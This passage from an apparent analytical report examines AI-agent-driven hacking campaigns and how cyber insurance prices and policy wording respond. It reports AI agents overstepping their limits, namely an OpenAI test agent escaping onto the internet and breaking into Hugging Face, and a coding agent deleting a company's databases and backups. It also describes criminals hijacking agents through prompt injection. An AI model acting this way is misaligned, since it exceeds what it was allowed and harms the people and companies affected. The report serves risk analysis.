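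Research on how much the operator's skill matters appears to conflict. Talos, Cisco's threat research team, studied logs that criminals left behind when using AI coding tools, and concluded that an actor's skill largely determines what AI can do for them. It described AI in expert hands as "a true force multiplier". Beginners got things roughly working but then couldn't improve them. One, who was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, had little idea how the program worked and spent much of the time arguing with a model that had begun to refuse requests.

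Anthropic's researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how far the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used predicted it equally poorly.

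These findings are compatible because they are about different things. Talos judged the quality of what people built, while Guru and colleagues scored what people asked the model to do and what might come of it. An unskilled criminal can still ask for something very dangerous. The skill ratings from Guru and colleagues are also rough, since Claude produced them from each account's prompts and tool use. An insurer would care most about which criminals succeed in causing losses, which neither measure captures directly.

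The Anthropic study suggests looking at how attackers use AI instead of how skilled they are. Most of the accounts used AI to prepare, and 69% had it develop tools of some kind. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, but these had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. The highest score, 100, went to the state-backed campaign of 2025. It used 30 techniques, no more than dozens of accounts with medium scores did, but stood out because its operators had built a system that let Claude carry out one stage after another by itself.

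In 2025 the attackers had to build that system, but a year later anyone can download Cairn, ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI for free. That availability seems more important than any single clever intrusion. The comparison is limited because the earlier campaign breached government and critical infrastructure targets, which are presumably harder to break into than medium-sized shops. The Korean case suggests that harder targets may be within reach too. If CrowdStrike is right, a 26-year-old used a free tool and a commercial coding agent to cause trouble for the country's banks.

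Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose the 832 accounts because there was enough detail to classify them, and a company that gets better at investigating will collect more detail on serious cases. Still, the rise fits the other evidence. The data stop in March, before any of the campaigns in the table.

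Beginners were succeeding as well. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that the research group OALABS recovered a novice's entire working directory. The novice had used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agents to do the reconnaissance and write the attack code, and had broken into 14 organisations and stolen sensitive data. AI had given the novice the ability to break in, but the novice had not been careful enough to avoid being identified, and the same files revealed the attacker's identity and location in Addis Ababa.

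Preparation may matter more than hacking skill. In July, a Chinese-speaking criminal had an agent scan more than 460 targets and breached three, less than 1%, according to CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026). The October hacker breached about 10%. The card-theft campaign launched 105 attack projects in those six days and compromised 27 companies, roughly a quarter of its targets if each project had a different one. All three operators used DeepSeek models, and two used Hermes. The card thief had first run a separate scanning agent for hundreds of hours and passed some of its reports to Cairn, so many of the attacks began with a known weakness.

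These percentages are only roughly comparable, because scanning a target takes much less effort than attacking it for a day, and each source defines a breach differently. But the range is wide enough to suggest that results depend a good deal on how the operator sets up the work. If so, success rates could rise as criminals copy one another's methods, even if the models stay the same.

### What careless operators can tell us

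Fagerland could watch these hackers only because they had left their panels open. Most of the computers he found running AI programs of this type required a login, and he could not see what happened behind it. Of the twenty-odd open panels he judged malicious, 14 belonged to a single cluster, so conclusions drawn from this sample about how criminals use Cairn largely describe one operation.

Almost all the other cases have the same weakness, because researchers found them through mistakes by the criminals or their agents. Gambit learned about Aur0ra from a server that the gang had accidentally exposed. TrendAI's three cases also came from exposed servers, and Talos worked from logs that criminals had left behind. The July scanning campaign was discovered because the agent itself made an error. CrowdStrike traced its suspect through personal details in AI coding sessions. These cases are therefore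 not independent confirmation that AI-equipped criminals are prolific and sloppy.

Anthropic's study is the main exception, because the company can see what people ask Claude to do whether or not they have secured their own servers. But it sees only its own customers and can study only those it catches, so a criminal who ran everything on DeepSeek would never appear in its figures.

One well-documented case is enough to show that agents can complete a complex intrusion without help, and the operator's carelessness doesn't change that. The sample is much less useful for estimating how many criminals work this way, how often they succeed, or what they do afterwards. For instance, Fagerland found no obvious state-backed activity, but the later espionage case that Unit 42 examined suggests that at least one state-backed group was using Cairn.

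An open panel is weak evidence that a hacker is incompetent, because Fagerland also found a considerable number that apparently belonged to legitimate security testers and exposed their clients' weaknesses. If professionals who are paid to find exposed systems left their own exposed, a criminal who did the same could be quite good at the rest of the job. Hackers who hide their panels may still be better at hacking, in which case the October campaign understates what agents can do. A search for open panels will also tend to find mass attackers first, because someone who starts dozens of panels has more chances to leave one open, so it could overstate the typical volume of attacks. A careful hacker who runs a single panel against a few wealthy companies would be harder to find and could cost an insurer more.

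## Whether cyber insurance is priced too low

Cyber insurance had been getting cheaper for about three years when Reuters reported the break-ins. *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) gives figures from the Insurance Information Institute (Triple-I), an insurer-funded American association. Rates had fallen 13% in 2025 and about another 5% so far in 2026. Total premiums worldwide were still growing, and Triple-I gave projections, apparently from the reinsurer Swiss Re, of $16.4 billion for 2026 and $17.1 billion for 2027.

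In the same months, insurers, brokers and rating agencies warned that AI would make attacks cheaper and more frequent. If insurers believed this, it seems odd that they kept cutting their prices.

Prices may have fallen because they had been too high. Insurers raised them steeply in 2021 and 2022, after a surge in ransomware (attacks that lock up a company's systems until it pays). In 2024, SecurityWeek's *Cyberinsurance Premiums are Going Down* argued that the fall since then probably owed more to insurers correcting their own overpricing than to customers improving their security. Prices that start high enough can fall for years before they are too low, so judging whether they are too low requires comparing them with claims.

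### How far prices have fallen

Triple-I's 13% for 2025 is higher than other estimates. Global cyber rates fell by 6% or 7% year on year in every quarter of 2025, based on the insurance broker Marsh's index of what customers pay at renewal, according to S&P Global (2025) and *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026). Premiums fell 11% across the cyber business of Lockton, another broker, Risk.net reported in *Cyber insurance premiums dropped unexpectedly in 2025*.

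Much of the difference probably comes from the mix of customers each broker serves, because price changes vary widely with company size. In a July article for S&P Global, Dyson (2026) gives Marsh's figures for the UK, where rates had fallen 7% on average. Mid-sized companies paid 12% less, and those with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion paid 19% less.

The decline slowed in 2026. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reports that Marsh's global cyber rate fell 4% in July to September, its thirteenth quarterly fall in a row, while the American rate was flat. A survey by the Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers, an American trade body, found that US premiums for cyber and eight other kinds of insurance fell in that quarter, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Commercial Property Premium Decreases of 6.2% Drive Overall Soft Q3*. The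 third-largest of the nine falls was 3.6%, and the fall for cyber was no larger. The two sources disagree slightly about whether American prices had stopped falling.

Total premiums grew because insurers sold more cover. Swiss Re had expected $15.6 billion of premiums in 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so $16.4 billion would be an increase of about 5%. If rates fell 5% over the same period, insurers would have to sell about 11% more cover to collect that amount.

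It is also unclear how much American cyber insurance premiums grew in 2025. The rating agency Fitch put the increase at nearly 11% (Asia Insurance Post, *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk*, 2026). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, put it at 3.5% (Hinton, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, 2026). AM Best, a rating agency that specialises in insurers, thought the total was basically flat. It attributed the apparent growth to the insurer Beazley moving a block of business from an offshore company to an American one (Hemenway, *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*, 2026).

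### The case that the market is sound

In mid-2026, people who sold cyber insurance in Britain mostly told Dyson that prices were adequate. Serena France-Hayhurst, who leads Marsh's cyber placement team there, said prices were still above pre-2019 levels and the insurers she dealt with found claims manageable. She also said a colleague had described the competition as "a bit of a bloodbath". Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel thought cyber insurance was probably doing relatively well for insurers generally. Vanessa Leemans of Axa XL said her company turned customers away when the price was too low.

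All three work for companies that make money when customers buy cyber insurance, and an insurer has little reason to tell a reporter that it is undercharging. Their statements are still some evidence, because an insurer that wanted to raise prices would have had a reason to say that prices were too low.

American claims data give them some support. The market's loss ratio in 2025 was 53%, according to Hinton. If staff, commissions and other expenses took another 35% of premiums, the total, which insurers call the combined ratio, would be 88%, and the average insurer would keep 12% of what it collected. The cost of claims could then rise by more than a fifth, with no change in prices, before the insurer lost money on its policies.

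*Soft Market, Hard Reality*, a mid-2026 analysis by the rating agency S&P Global Ratings, tries to explain why most cyber insurers stayed profitable as the threats grew. Insurers withdrew from unprofitable kinds of customer or charged them more, expanded where results were good, and required customers to have decent security. Customers also spent more on defence and detected intrusions sooner, which limited the damage. Insurers pay S&P for ratings, but S&P has to defend those ratings if the insurers later lose money, so it has less reason than a broker to be optimistic.

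Competition and spare capital explain the price cuts. Marsh pointed to strong financial results, new insurers, cheap reinsurance and more capacity from managing general agents. The market for catastrophe bonds also suggests that capital is plentiful. Investors in these bonds lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, which gives insurers an alternative to reinsurance. S&P counted only one new cyber issue in 2026, for $35 million, and attributed this mainly to the amount of ordinary reinsurance available. Prices could still be too low, because investors who have not yet seen a very bad year could supply too much capital.

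Triple-I wants more small and mid-sized businesses to buy cyber insurance, since only 10% to 20% of them do, and argues that lower rates should help. Its members would gain from the extra sales, but the businesses might benefit too. An underpriced policy is still valid, and the insurer's shareholders and reinsurers bear the loss unless the insurer fails. The business risks a sharp price increase at a later renewal. Triple-I also suspects that price may not be the main obstacle and that many owners misunderstand the product. If so, further price cuts would bring in few new customers.

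### The case that prices are too low

The American loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, its second consecutive annual increase. It had last been above 50% during the pandemic's ransomware surge. AM Best warned in June that insurers would find it hard to reverse the trend while prices kept falling. Its analyst Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that the earlier surge had raised prices immediately, whereas this time prices were falling even faster as losses rose. But a month later AM Best kept its outlook for the global market at "stable" and still considered the business profitable, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

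A loss ratio can rise without any increase in attacks, because falling prices also raise it. If claims per unit of cover had stayed the same, a price cut of about 8% would have been enough to raise the ratio from 48.7% to 53%. The 13% fall in prices reported by Triple-I would explain more than the whole rise, while the 3% fall Marsh reported for the US in late 2025 would explain well under half. The higher loss ratio is therefore good evidence that insurers' margins shrank, but much weaker evidence that criminals became more dangerous.

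Loss ratios also varied widely between insurers. Among the biggest, Hinton lists 88% at Berkshire Hathaway, 74% at QBE and 73% at At-Bay. With the 35% expense ratio assumed above, all three would have lost money. Beazley reported only 16%, which is hard to reconcile with the 48.5% that, according to the American Academy of Actuaries, it had reported for cyber in the first half of 2025. The block of business Beazley moved may explain the gap, because policies that are new to a company bring in premiums before claims. If Beazley's American loss ratio had also been 48.5%, the ratio for the whole market would have been up to two and a half points higher.

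Claims from customers and other outsiders make the 2025 result even less certain. AM Best said these claims were trending up 30%, and they take longer to settle than an insured company's own costs, so insurers have to estimate what they will cost. If the estimates are too low, the 2025 result will look worse in a few years than it does now.

An even bigger problem with relying on the loss ratio is that an ordinary year doesn't include the worst possible event. The NAIC considers accumulation the defining challenge of the current market, and notes that three companies run more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure. As an invented example, if a single failure cost insurers three times their annual premiums once every 20 years, they would need to set aside 15% of premiums every year to pay for it. With 53% for ordinary claims and 35% for expenses, their total costs would be 103% of premiums,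 so the market would lose money in the long run while reporting a profit in almost every year. Nobody knows the size or frequency of such an event, so people can accept all the claims data and still disagree about whether the price is right.

Some insurers think the margin has already gone. Jeffrey Gonlin is chief underwriter at Emergence, which insures cyber risks in Australia and New Zealand. *The easy money is gone* (Wood, 2026) reports that in June he said he did not believe there was "40 or 50% fat left in pricing", though some rivals were still undercutting aggressively. Gonlin would benefit if those rivals charged more. The actuarial firm Finity, which has less at stake, projected a loss for cyber insurers in Australia. But Taylor Fry, another actuarial firm, expected a combined ratio of 81% there in the 2027 financial year, which would be a healthy profit. The two forecasts may not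 cover exactly the same period, but the gap between them is still remarkable for one fairly small market.

Brokers also saw limited room for more cuts. Lockton reported in February that insurers themselves thought prices were near the lower end of what was sustainable, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber market approaching critical turning point in 2026, DUAL warns*. Lockton still expected further cuts because insurers in London had aggressive growth targets and new competitors were arriving. Sam Cheshire, who heads cyber insurance for British businesses at the broker Gallagher, said there was "not too much rate left to take off", especially for smaller companies. He said in Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers question whether the soft market is sustainable* that insurers had started competing with broader policy wording and extra services.

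Rate figures can miss price cuts that take the form of broader coverage. If a policy costs the same as last year but now also covers income lost when a supplier goes down, the customer gets more for the same money. The flat US rate in Marsh's index may therefore hide some continued softening in prices. S&P Global Ratings says this extension also increases accumulation, the risk that one event leads to many claims, because many customers may depend on the same supplier.

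The warnings about AI are less specific than the claims figures. Moody's, which sells credit ratings and risk models, said attackers could now find weaknesses at machine speed and do in hours what used to take weeks (Recamara, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, 2026). Fitch expected more frequent attacks and thought companies would discover flaws faster than they could fix them (*Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks*, 2026). The NAIC linked several such trends to pressures that the rate cuts did not yet reflect. The NAIC sells no insurance, and its members have to deal with insurers that fail, so it probably leans towards caution. None of the three estimated how much more insurers should charge. Burgess told Dyson that the industry talked a lot about AI agents causing mass claims but had not seen much of it yet.

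### Signs that prices are about to rise

By September, loss ratios were rising and American customers were finding price reductions harder to get. Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, took this as a sign that the soft market might be near its floor. On October 9, Insurance Insider's *Knowledge gap stymies cyber growth in middle market ‘meatball’* quoted Rachel Rossini, an underwriting manager at Axa XL, who was starting to see "signs of the market firming". She also said she was hoping the market had reached its bottom, though her employer would collect more per policy if prices rose. The same article reported that the companies supplying capital had largely not pulled back.

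S&P's view changed during the year. In February it thought American margins were thin and rates were drifting towards inadequate levels, according to Intelligent Insurer's *S&P sees cyber growth in LatAm and Asia* (2026). In mid-2026 it set out two possible futures. In one, insurers raise rates gradually and stay profitable. In the other, they keep undercharging for a year or two, lose money, and then raise prices sharply while offering less cover. S&P considered the first more likely, mainly because American rates were falling more slowly.

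In December it judged that American rates had reached a plateau and might rise in the second half of 2027 (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*). European prices remained under pressure, and results there were deteriorating faster. Marsh had seen a similar split in the spring, when American prices were close to flat and European customers were still getting large reductions. Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins are all American companies, so they are probably closer to a price increase than a comparable German company.

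Forecasts of this kind have failed recently. Risk.net's *Cyber insurance costs expected to rise as loss ratios worsen* reported that insurers expected prices to stop falling and start rising in 2025. Lockton's premiums then fell by 11%. The prediction for 2027 has better support because the decline in American prices has slowed, but a few large insurers seeking growth could still delay the increase.

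### Why prices respond late

A policy normally fixes its price for a year. A shop that renewed on October 1, 2026 will pay the same premium until the end of September 2027, whatever its insurer learned from Reuters on October 19. If an insurer's renewals are spread evenly over the year and it charges 10% more at each renewal from January 1, its premium income for that year's cover will be only 5% higher, and it will get the full 10% in the second year.

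The insurer also has to find out that its costs have gone up. Suppose the hacker's agents got into that shop in early October. The owner might not notice until January that somebody had altered the payment page, and the card networks might not demand money until the summer. The insurer may still not know what the break-in will cost when it prices the next renewal.

Competition can hold prices down even after insurers know that expected losses have risen. The invented shop from earlier in the report pays $3,200 a year and has an expected loss of $2,000. Suppose that many small AI-run attacks raise the expected loss to $2,400. To keep the same loss ratio of 62.5%, the insurer would have to charge $3,840. If a rival still offers $3,200, the shop's broker will point this out. If the insurer matches that price, it can expect to have $800 left after claims to put towards its expenses, whereas if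 it refuses, it probably loses the customer and still has to pay most of its staff. Matching is the better choice for that one renewal, and every insurer faces the same choice, so prices can stay below the level that all of them privately consider adequate.

Reinsurers can break this deadlock. Many insurers pass a large share of their cyber business to reinsurers, so if reinsurers charge more or set stricter terms, many insurers face higher costs at once and fewer can afford to undercut competitors. S&P Global Ratings expects reinsurers to play the central role in determining which of its two scenarios occurs. Many reinsurance contracts renew on January 1, so the first obvious opportunity for a change is the start of 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, though, Marsh still described reinsurance terms as favourable.

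Prices can move fast when losses are large, widespread and quick to appear. Ransomware met all three conditions in 2020 and 2021. Its losses appeared quickly because a company locked out of its systems calls its insurer the same day. Hidden access to a medium-sized shop meets none of these conditions, so prices would probably respond slowly even if the October campaign is as important as Fagerland thinks.

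### Whether the October campaign changed prices

No published rate figure yet shows an effect of the campaign. The quarterly data from Marsh and the brokers' council came out after the Reuters story, but they cover July to September. The hacker started on September 25, but no underwriter knew about it at the time. Insurance Journal published Triple-I's figures on October 16, three days before the Reuters story, and Snape's report and Rossini's remark also came before it.

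In the United States, the decline in prices began slowing even earlier. Marsh recorded a 3% fall at the end of 2025, almost no change in early 2026, and none in the third quarter. A small increase in early 2027 would continue that trend, so it would be weak evidence that the campaign had raised prices. S&P's December forecast came after the news, but it also fits the earlier trend.

Much more damaging attacks have failed to raise prices. In 2025 hackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, but the market did not harden. Dyson writes that this was partly because some victims of that year's big attacks had little or no insurance. Will Slater of Gallagher told S&P Global that none of Gallagher's insurers had said they would stop covering British retailers, manufacturers or airlines. The 2026 break-ins, which have caused no confirmed insured losses, are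 therefore unlikely to raise prices.

The campaign could still affect some customers' rates without changing the average. David Warr, who manages QBE's cyber business in the UK, expected insurers to raise prices industry by industry if attacks on particular industries increased. Any effect would therefore be most likely to appear among medium-sized online shops in the four countries the hacker targeted. For example, their rates might rise 4% in the first half of 2027 while those of similar-sized companies without online shops fall 2% (these numbers are also invented). That six-point gap could suggest that the campaign had an effect if the two groups' rates had moved together before October 2026 and the gap was smaller in countries the hacker didn't target.

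American insurers in the regulated part of the market generally have to file their rates with the states, and a filing might cite automated attacks on shops as a reason for an increase. But these insurers wrote only 28% of cyber premiums in 2025. Most of the rest came from surplus lines insurers, which specialise in harder risks and have much more freedom to set prices, so an underwriter's internal guidance or a reinsurer's renewal terms might be more revealing. The most convincing evidence would be claims from the breached sites and then higher quotes from the insurers that had paid them.

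Even then, it would be hard to rule out the September card thefts as the cause. They also involved AI agents and online shops, came only weeks earlier, and did much more known damage. They would have given an insurer a stronger reason to raise its prices for shops in 2027 than the campaign that Reuters reported in October.

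## Whether existing policies cover attacks carried out by AI agents

The October victims that had cyber insurance were probably covered. AI agents carried out the attacks, but a criminal chose the targets and the goal, and insurers have paid for break-ins by criminals using automated tools for years. Assured (2026), a British cyber insurance broker, wrote in April that it knew of no case in which an insurer had denied a cyber claim because of AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because Assured sells these policies and was writing about five months before the campaign began.

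Cover is much less certain when an agent causes harm that no criminal ordered. Several AI developers disclosed incidents of this kind in the summer of 2026, and those incidents prompted much of the industry's discussion of policy wording. Many of the doubts raised in that discussion concerned a different kind of event from the October break-ins, but someone who read it after the October news could easily conclude that a hacked shop had no cover.

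### When a criminal directs the agents

Cyber policies usually pay after a security failure, which they commonly define to include unauthorized access to the customer's computer system. The October break-ins meet that definition because the agents got into the websites, and in some cases left tools there, without the owners' consent. Some policies also require the intruder to be a third party or a person acting maliciously, and the hacker who set the agents running was both.

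This wording does not depend on how many steps the hacker took by hand. The hacker asked for access and left the route to the agents, which weakens the argument an insurer could try to make that the agents made the important decisions, such as which of a company's systems to attack. American and English courts also tend to read a clause with two reasonable meanings in the customer's favour, because the insurer wrote it.

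Some insurers now mention AI in their definition of a security failure. Coalition (2024) announced an endorsement (a policy amendment) that counts an "AI security event" as a kind of security failure or data breach. Coalition describes this as an event in which AI technology "caused a failure of computer systems' security". That description doesn't depend on who owned the AI or whether anyone was directing it, so the endorsement fits a criminal's agents and perhaps a runaway agent. But security must still have failed, and if an agent with valid permission does something foolish, the security may have worked as intended.

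If a policy already insures a breach and AI is only one way of causing it, it is unclear whether an AI clause of this kind expands the cover, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The clause may mainly help a hacked shop by leaving the insurer one less point to dispute.

### How insurers revised their wording

Reuters reported in August, in the article about rogue agents that Claims Journal reprinted, that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their traditional cyber policies and adapting the language. It quoted no new clause from any of them. Ryan Kratz, who heads cyber insurance in North America for MSIG USA, said that insurers would need to keep reviewing their wording, but he did not describe any changes MSIG had made. Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" and said that QBE's cyber policy still covers the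 losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. By that standard, QBE would cover the October break-ins. A Beazley spokesperson said that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that Beazley was developing new cover.

Beazley's changes followed in September. In Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026), Alessandro Lezzi, Beazley's head of cyber risks, said a new endorsement made clear that clients were protected in a cyber attack, "AI-driven or otherwise". CFC, another specialist insurer, was adding explicit AI cover across its products. Beazley called its amendment a "clarifying endorsement", according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026), so it presumably covers few claims that Beazley would previously have refused.

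*What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that the endorsement dealt with attackers' AI but left open questions about a client's own. Eight days later, Beazley announced separate cover for some of those risks, described in a later edition of Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). One part protects a business that shuts down its own malfunctioning AI before it does serious harm. Another helps with regulatory investigations and fines after unintentional misuse. Beazley therefore seems to treat a criminal's AI as part of an ordinary cyber attack, and a client's own AI as a risk that needs extra wording. It announced both the endorsement and the separate cover weeks before Reuters reported the October campaign.

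Policies that explicitly cover an AI-related loss can set a lower payout limit for it. According to Life Insurance International, the Financial Times reported in April that QBE and Beazley had drafted wording to restrict certain AI-related payouts. These included payouts for regulatory fines linked to AI and for "LLMjacking", the use of stolen access to a company's AI account. Assured thought the newspaper had been too negative. It argued that most policies had never explicitly covered LLMjacking, so a capped amount was clearer than an ambiguous clause. QBE told Assured that it was expanding cover where there had been gaps.

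Salangsang (2026) is more cautious, warning in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that a policy with $5 million of cover might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Both views can be right, depending on what the lower limit applies to. A limit that applies only to stolen AI usage would not reduce what a hacked shop can recover, but a limit on every loss that AI causes could cap the shop's payout at $500,000 for a break-in that would be covered up to $5 million if a human had carried it out.

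### When there is no criminal

The OpenAI agent that escaped from a test in July used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Garlick (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* that OpenAI had told the agent to test its hacking abilities, but that it went onto the open internet without being told to. Hugging Face's chief executive said there had been no malicious intent.

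If Hugging Face had a policy that covered any unauthorized access, it could probably have claimed for its costs, because for the victim this was like any other break-in. A policy that required a malicious act by a person might not have covered them, since the attack arguably involved neither malice nor a person. A definition based on what happened to a company's systems protects it better than one based on who did it, because the company can't control whether an intruder is a person or an AI agent.

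A company may find it harder to claim when its own agent does the damage. Salangsang writes that in April a coding agent deleted databases and backups at PocketOS Software in nine seconds, using a credential that carried too many permissions. Nobody had broken in, so a policy that insures only security failures might pay nothing. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, and that coverage might pay to restore the data and replace lost income.

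Claims Journal describes a less clear-cut case in which a company gives an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The agent's access was authorized at first and arguably became unauthorized when it went beyond the job, but the insurer and the customer could disagree about when that happened, or whether it did. Many policies cover an employee who misuses legitimate access, but that wording may not help here because an AI agent isn't an employee.

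A criminal can also hijack a company's own agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads. An attacker is involved in that case, but the company itself gave the agent its access. Coalition says concern about prompt injection was one reason it now includes AI-specific events in its standard definition of a security failure.

Philip James, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, told Garlick that insurers would probably cover AI that has some human oversight, but that fully autonomous agents could cause problems. This distinction makes sense for a policyholder's own AI, because the policyholder decides how closely to supervise it, but it suits outside attacks less well. The October agents worked with almost no supervision, so a loosely written exclusion for "autonomous AI" could remove cover from the shops they attacked, even though the shops had no say in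 how the hacker ran the agents.

### The argument over AI exclusions

Insurers have a serious reason to limit AI risk, because one error can cause many claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods and lead to thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little history for estimating how often this will happen. Salangsang recounts that an executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

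People in the industry disagree about how far AI exclusions have spread. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, wrote in July that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. But in August Greg Eskins, Marsh's global cyber product leader, said insurers recognised that they need to keep offering a product that responds to these events, and Reuters found that insurers were mostly clarifying existing wording. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI.

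There is much less disagreement about cyber insurance alone. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, describes cyber policies as the most stable source of AI cover for now. Fenwick found the broadest AI exclusions in policies covering employment disputes or lawsuits against directors and officers. The firm also warns that insurers can reduce cover by revising definitions, without adding a clause labelled as an AI exclusion.

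Some executives were also discussing narrower exclusions for cyber policies. Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions told Reuters that one concern was a single AI model or platform contributing to losses at many organisations at once. She was talking about systemic events, but the October hacker also used the same few models and the same program against every site. An exclusion for any loss to which a widely used model contributed could therefore apply to these break-ins, even though the agents attacked the sites separately.

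On October 15, four days before the Reuters story about the break-ins, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, also quotes Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business. Studer divided AI risks into those that evolve from existing risks and those that expose gaps in existing products. For the first kind, he said, it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss.

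Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, and exclusions make policies harder to recommend. Doyle also mentioned "very limited claim activity to date", which supports both sides, since insurers have few losses to justify an exclusion but also few to base a price on.

The October campaign supports Studer's point. We know that AI agents were involved only because the hacker left the Cairn panels open. An investigator at one of the shops would have found server requests and unfamiliar files, and might not have been able to tell whether a person or an agent was behind them. Under an AI exclusion, two shops with the same damage could get different decisions on their claims because one hacker carelessly left evidence of AI use. The insurer Chubb suggests in a guide for brokers that they ask whether an exclusion applies when AI is only part of the cause. As more criminals use AI for part of their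 work, a broad exclusion would remove more of the coverage that customers bought a cyber policy for.

Insurers can limit their exposure to many claims from one event without mentioning AI. Beazley's *Catastrophic Cyber Risks* describes an endorsement that applies a 50% sublimit when a cloud provider's outage lasts more than 72 hours. Both sides can check how long an outage lasted, but they could spend months arguing about how much of a break-in AI carried out.

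### What an absolute exclusion says

In April, Jonathan Hopkins of the law firm DAC Beachcroft presented an "absolute exclusion" for AI to a policy-wording forum at the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market. The clause, set out in *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), applies to "any Claim made against any Insured". It therefore removes cover for claims by other people, such as customers whose card details have leaked, but as written it would not affect cover for the cost of a shop's own investigation or its lost income.

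The claim must be "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" something on a list. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only some causal connection, so AI need not be the main cause of the loss.

The first item on the list is the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Because of the word "alleged", the exclusion can apply if a claimant merely says that AI was used. If a customer sues the shop, mentioning the hacker's AI agents could therefore help to remove the insurance that would have paid the customer, so the customer's lawyer has a good reason to leave them out. Fenwick says that cover for AI claims in general often depends on how the claimant describes what went wrong.

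The exclusion applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", which includes a hacker. A shop that had never used AI could therefore lose its cover for customers' lawsuits because a criminal used AI to attack it. If the wording were limited to AI used by the insured company or on its behalf, the insurer could avoid covering the company's own AI projects without removing this cover from hacked shops.

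Hopkins also gives a sample definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The DeepSeek and Claude models in the October campaign clearly fit this definition. The exclusion also lists a company's failure to detect content that someone else made with AI, which could include a fraudulent email written by a chatbot.

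This clause is written for liability claims, and Fenwick found exclusions of this type mainly in management liability policies. After a break-in, it would most likely affect a company's directors, if investors sued them for neglecting security and the insurer cited the hacker's use of AI.

General liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage among other things, can carry a different exclusion. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced an optional one for generative AI. Lyons reports that form CG4047 excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. As he reports it, the wording would apply to the hacker's AI as well as the shop's own. The shop would probably lose little coverage, because insurers added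 many cyber exclusions to these policies after an earlier dispute over hacking losses. Some owners may still be surprised, because many businesses have long assumed their general liability policy might help with digital losses, as Karg (2026) writes in *In a Shifting Digital-Risk Landscape, Is Your GL Policy Leaving You Exposed?*

### A shop with a vendor-run website

Suppose a shop pays an outside vendor to run its website, as Cummins did with the site it was investigating. In October, a criminal's AI agents break into the vendor's server. In January, the criminal alters the payment page and starts copying card details, and the shop finds out in March. Several insurance policies might cover the losses.

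| Policy | Whom it protects | What it might pay for | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's cyber policy | The shop | Investigation, letters to customers, lost sales, lawsuits, card network charges | Whether the vendor's server counts as the shop's computer system |
| Vendor's cyber policy | The vendor | The vendor's own investigation and repairs | Which insurer pays for work that helps both companies |
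| Vendor's technology errors and omissions policy | The vendor | The shop's claim that the vendor failed to secure the site | Limits on liability in the contract; whether there is one claim or many |
| Shop's general liability policy | The shop | Probably nothing | Cyber and AI exclusions |
| Shop's directors' and officers' policy | The shop's directors | A lawsuit by investors over poor oversight | An absolute AI exclusion |

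The shop would probably claim on its own cyber policy first. Customers gave their card details to the shop, and the law often requires the shop to tell them about the theft, even if the weakness was on another company's server. Some policies define the policyholder's computer system to include systems that a vendor operates for it under a written contract, while others include only systems that the policyholder owns or controls. Lost sales may fall under a separate part of the policy for failures at suppliers, often with a lower limit.

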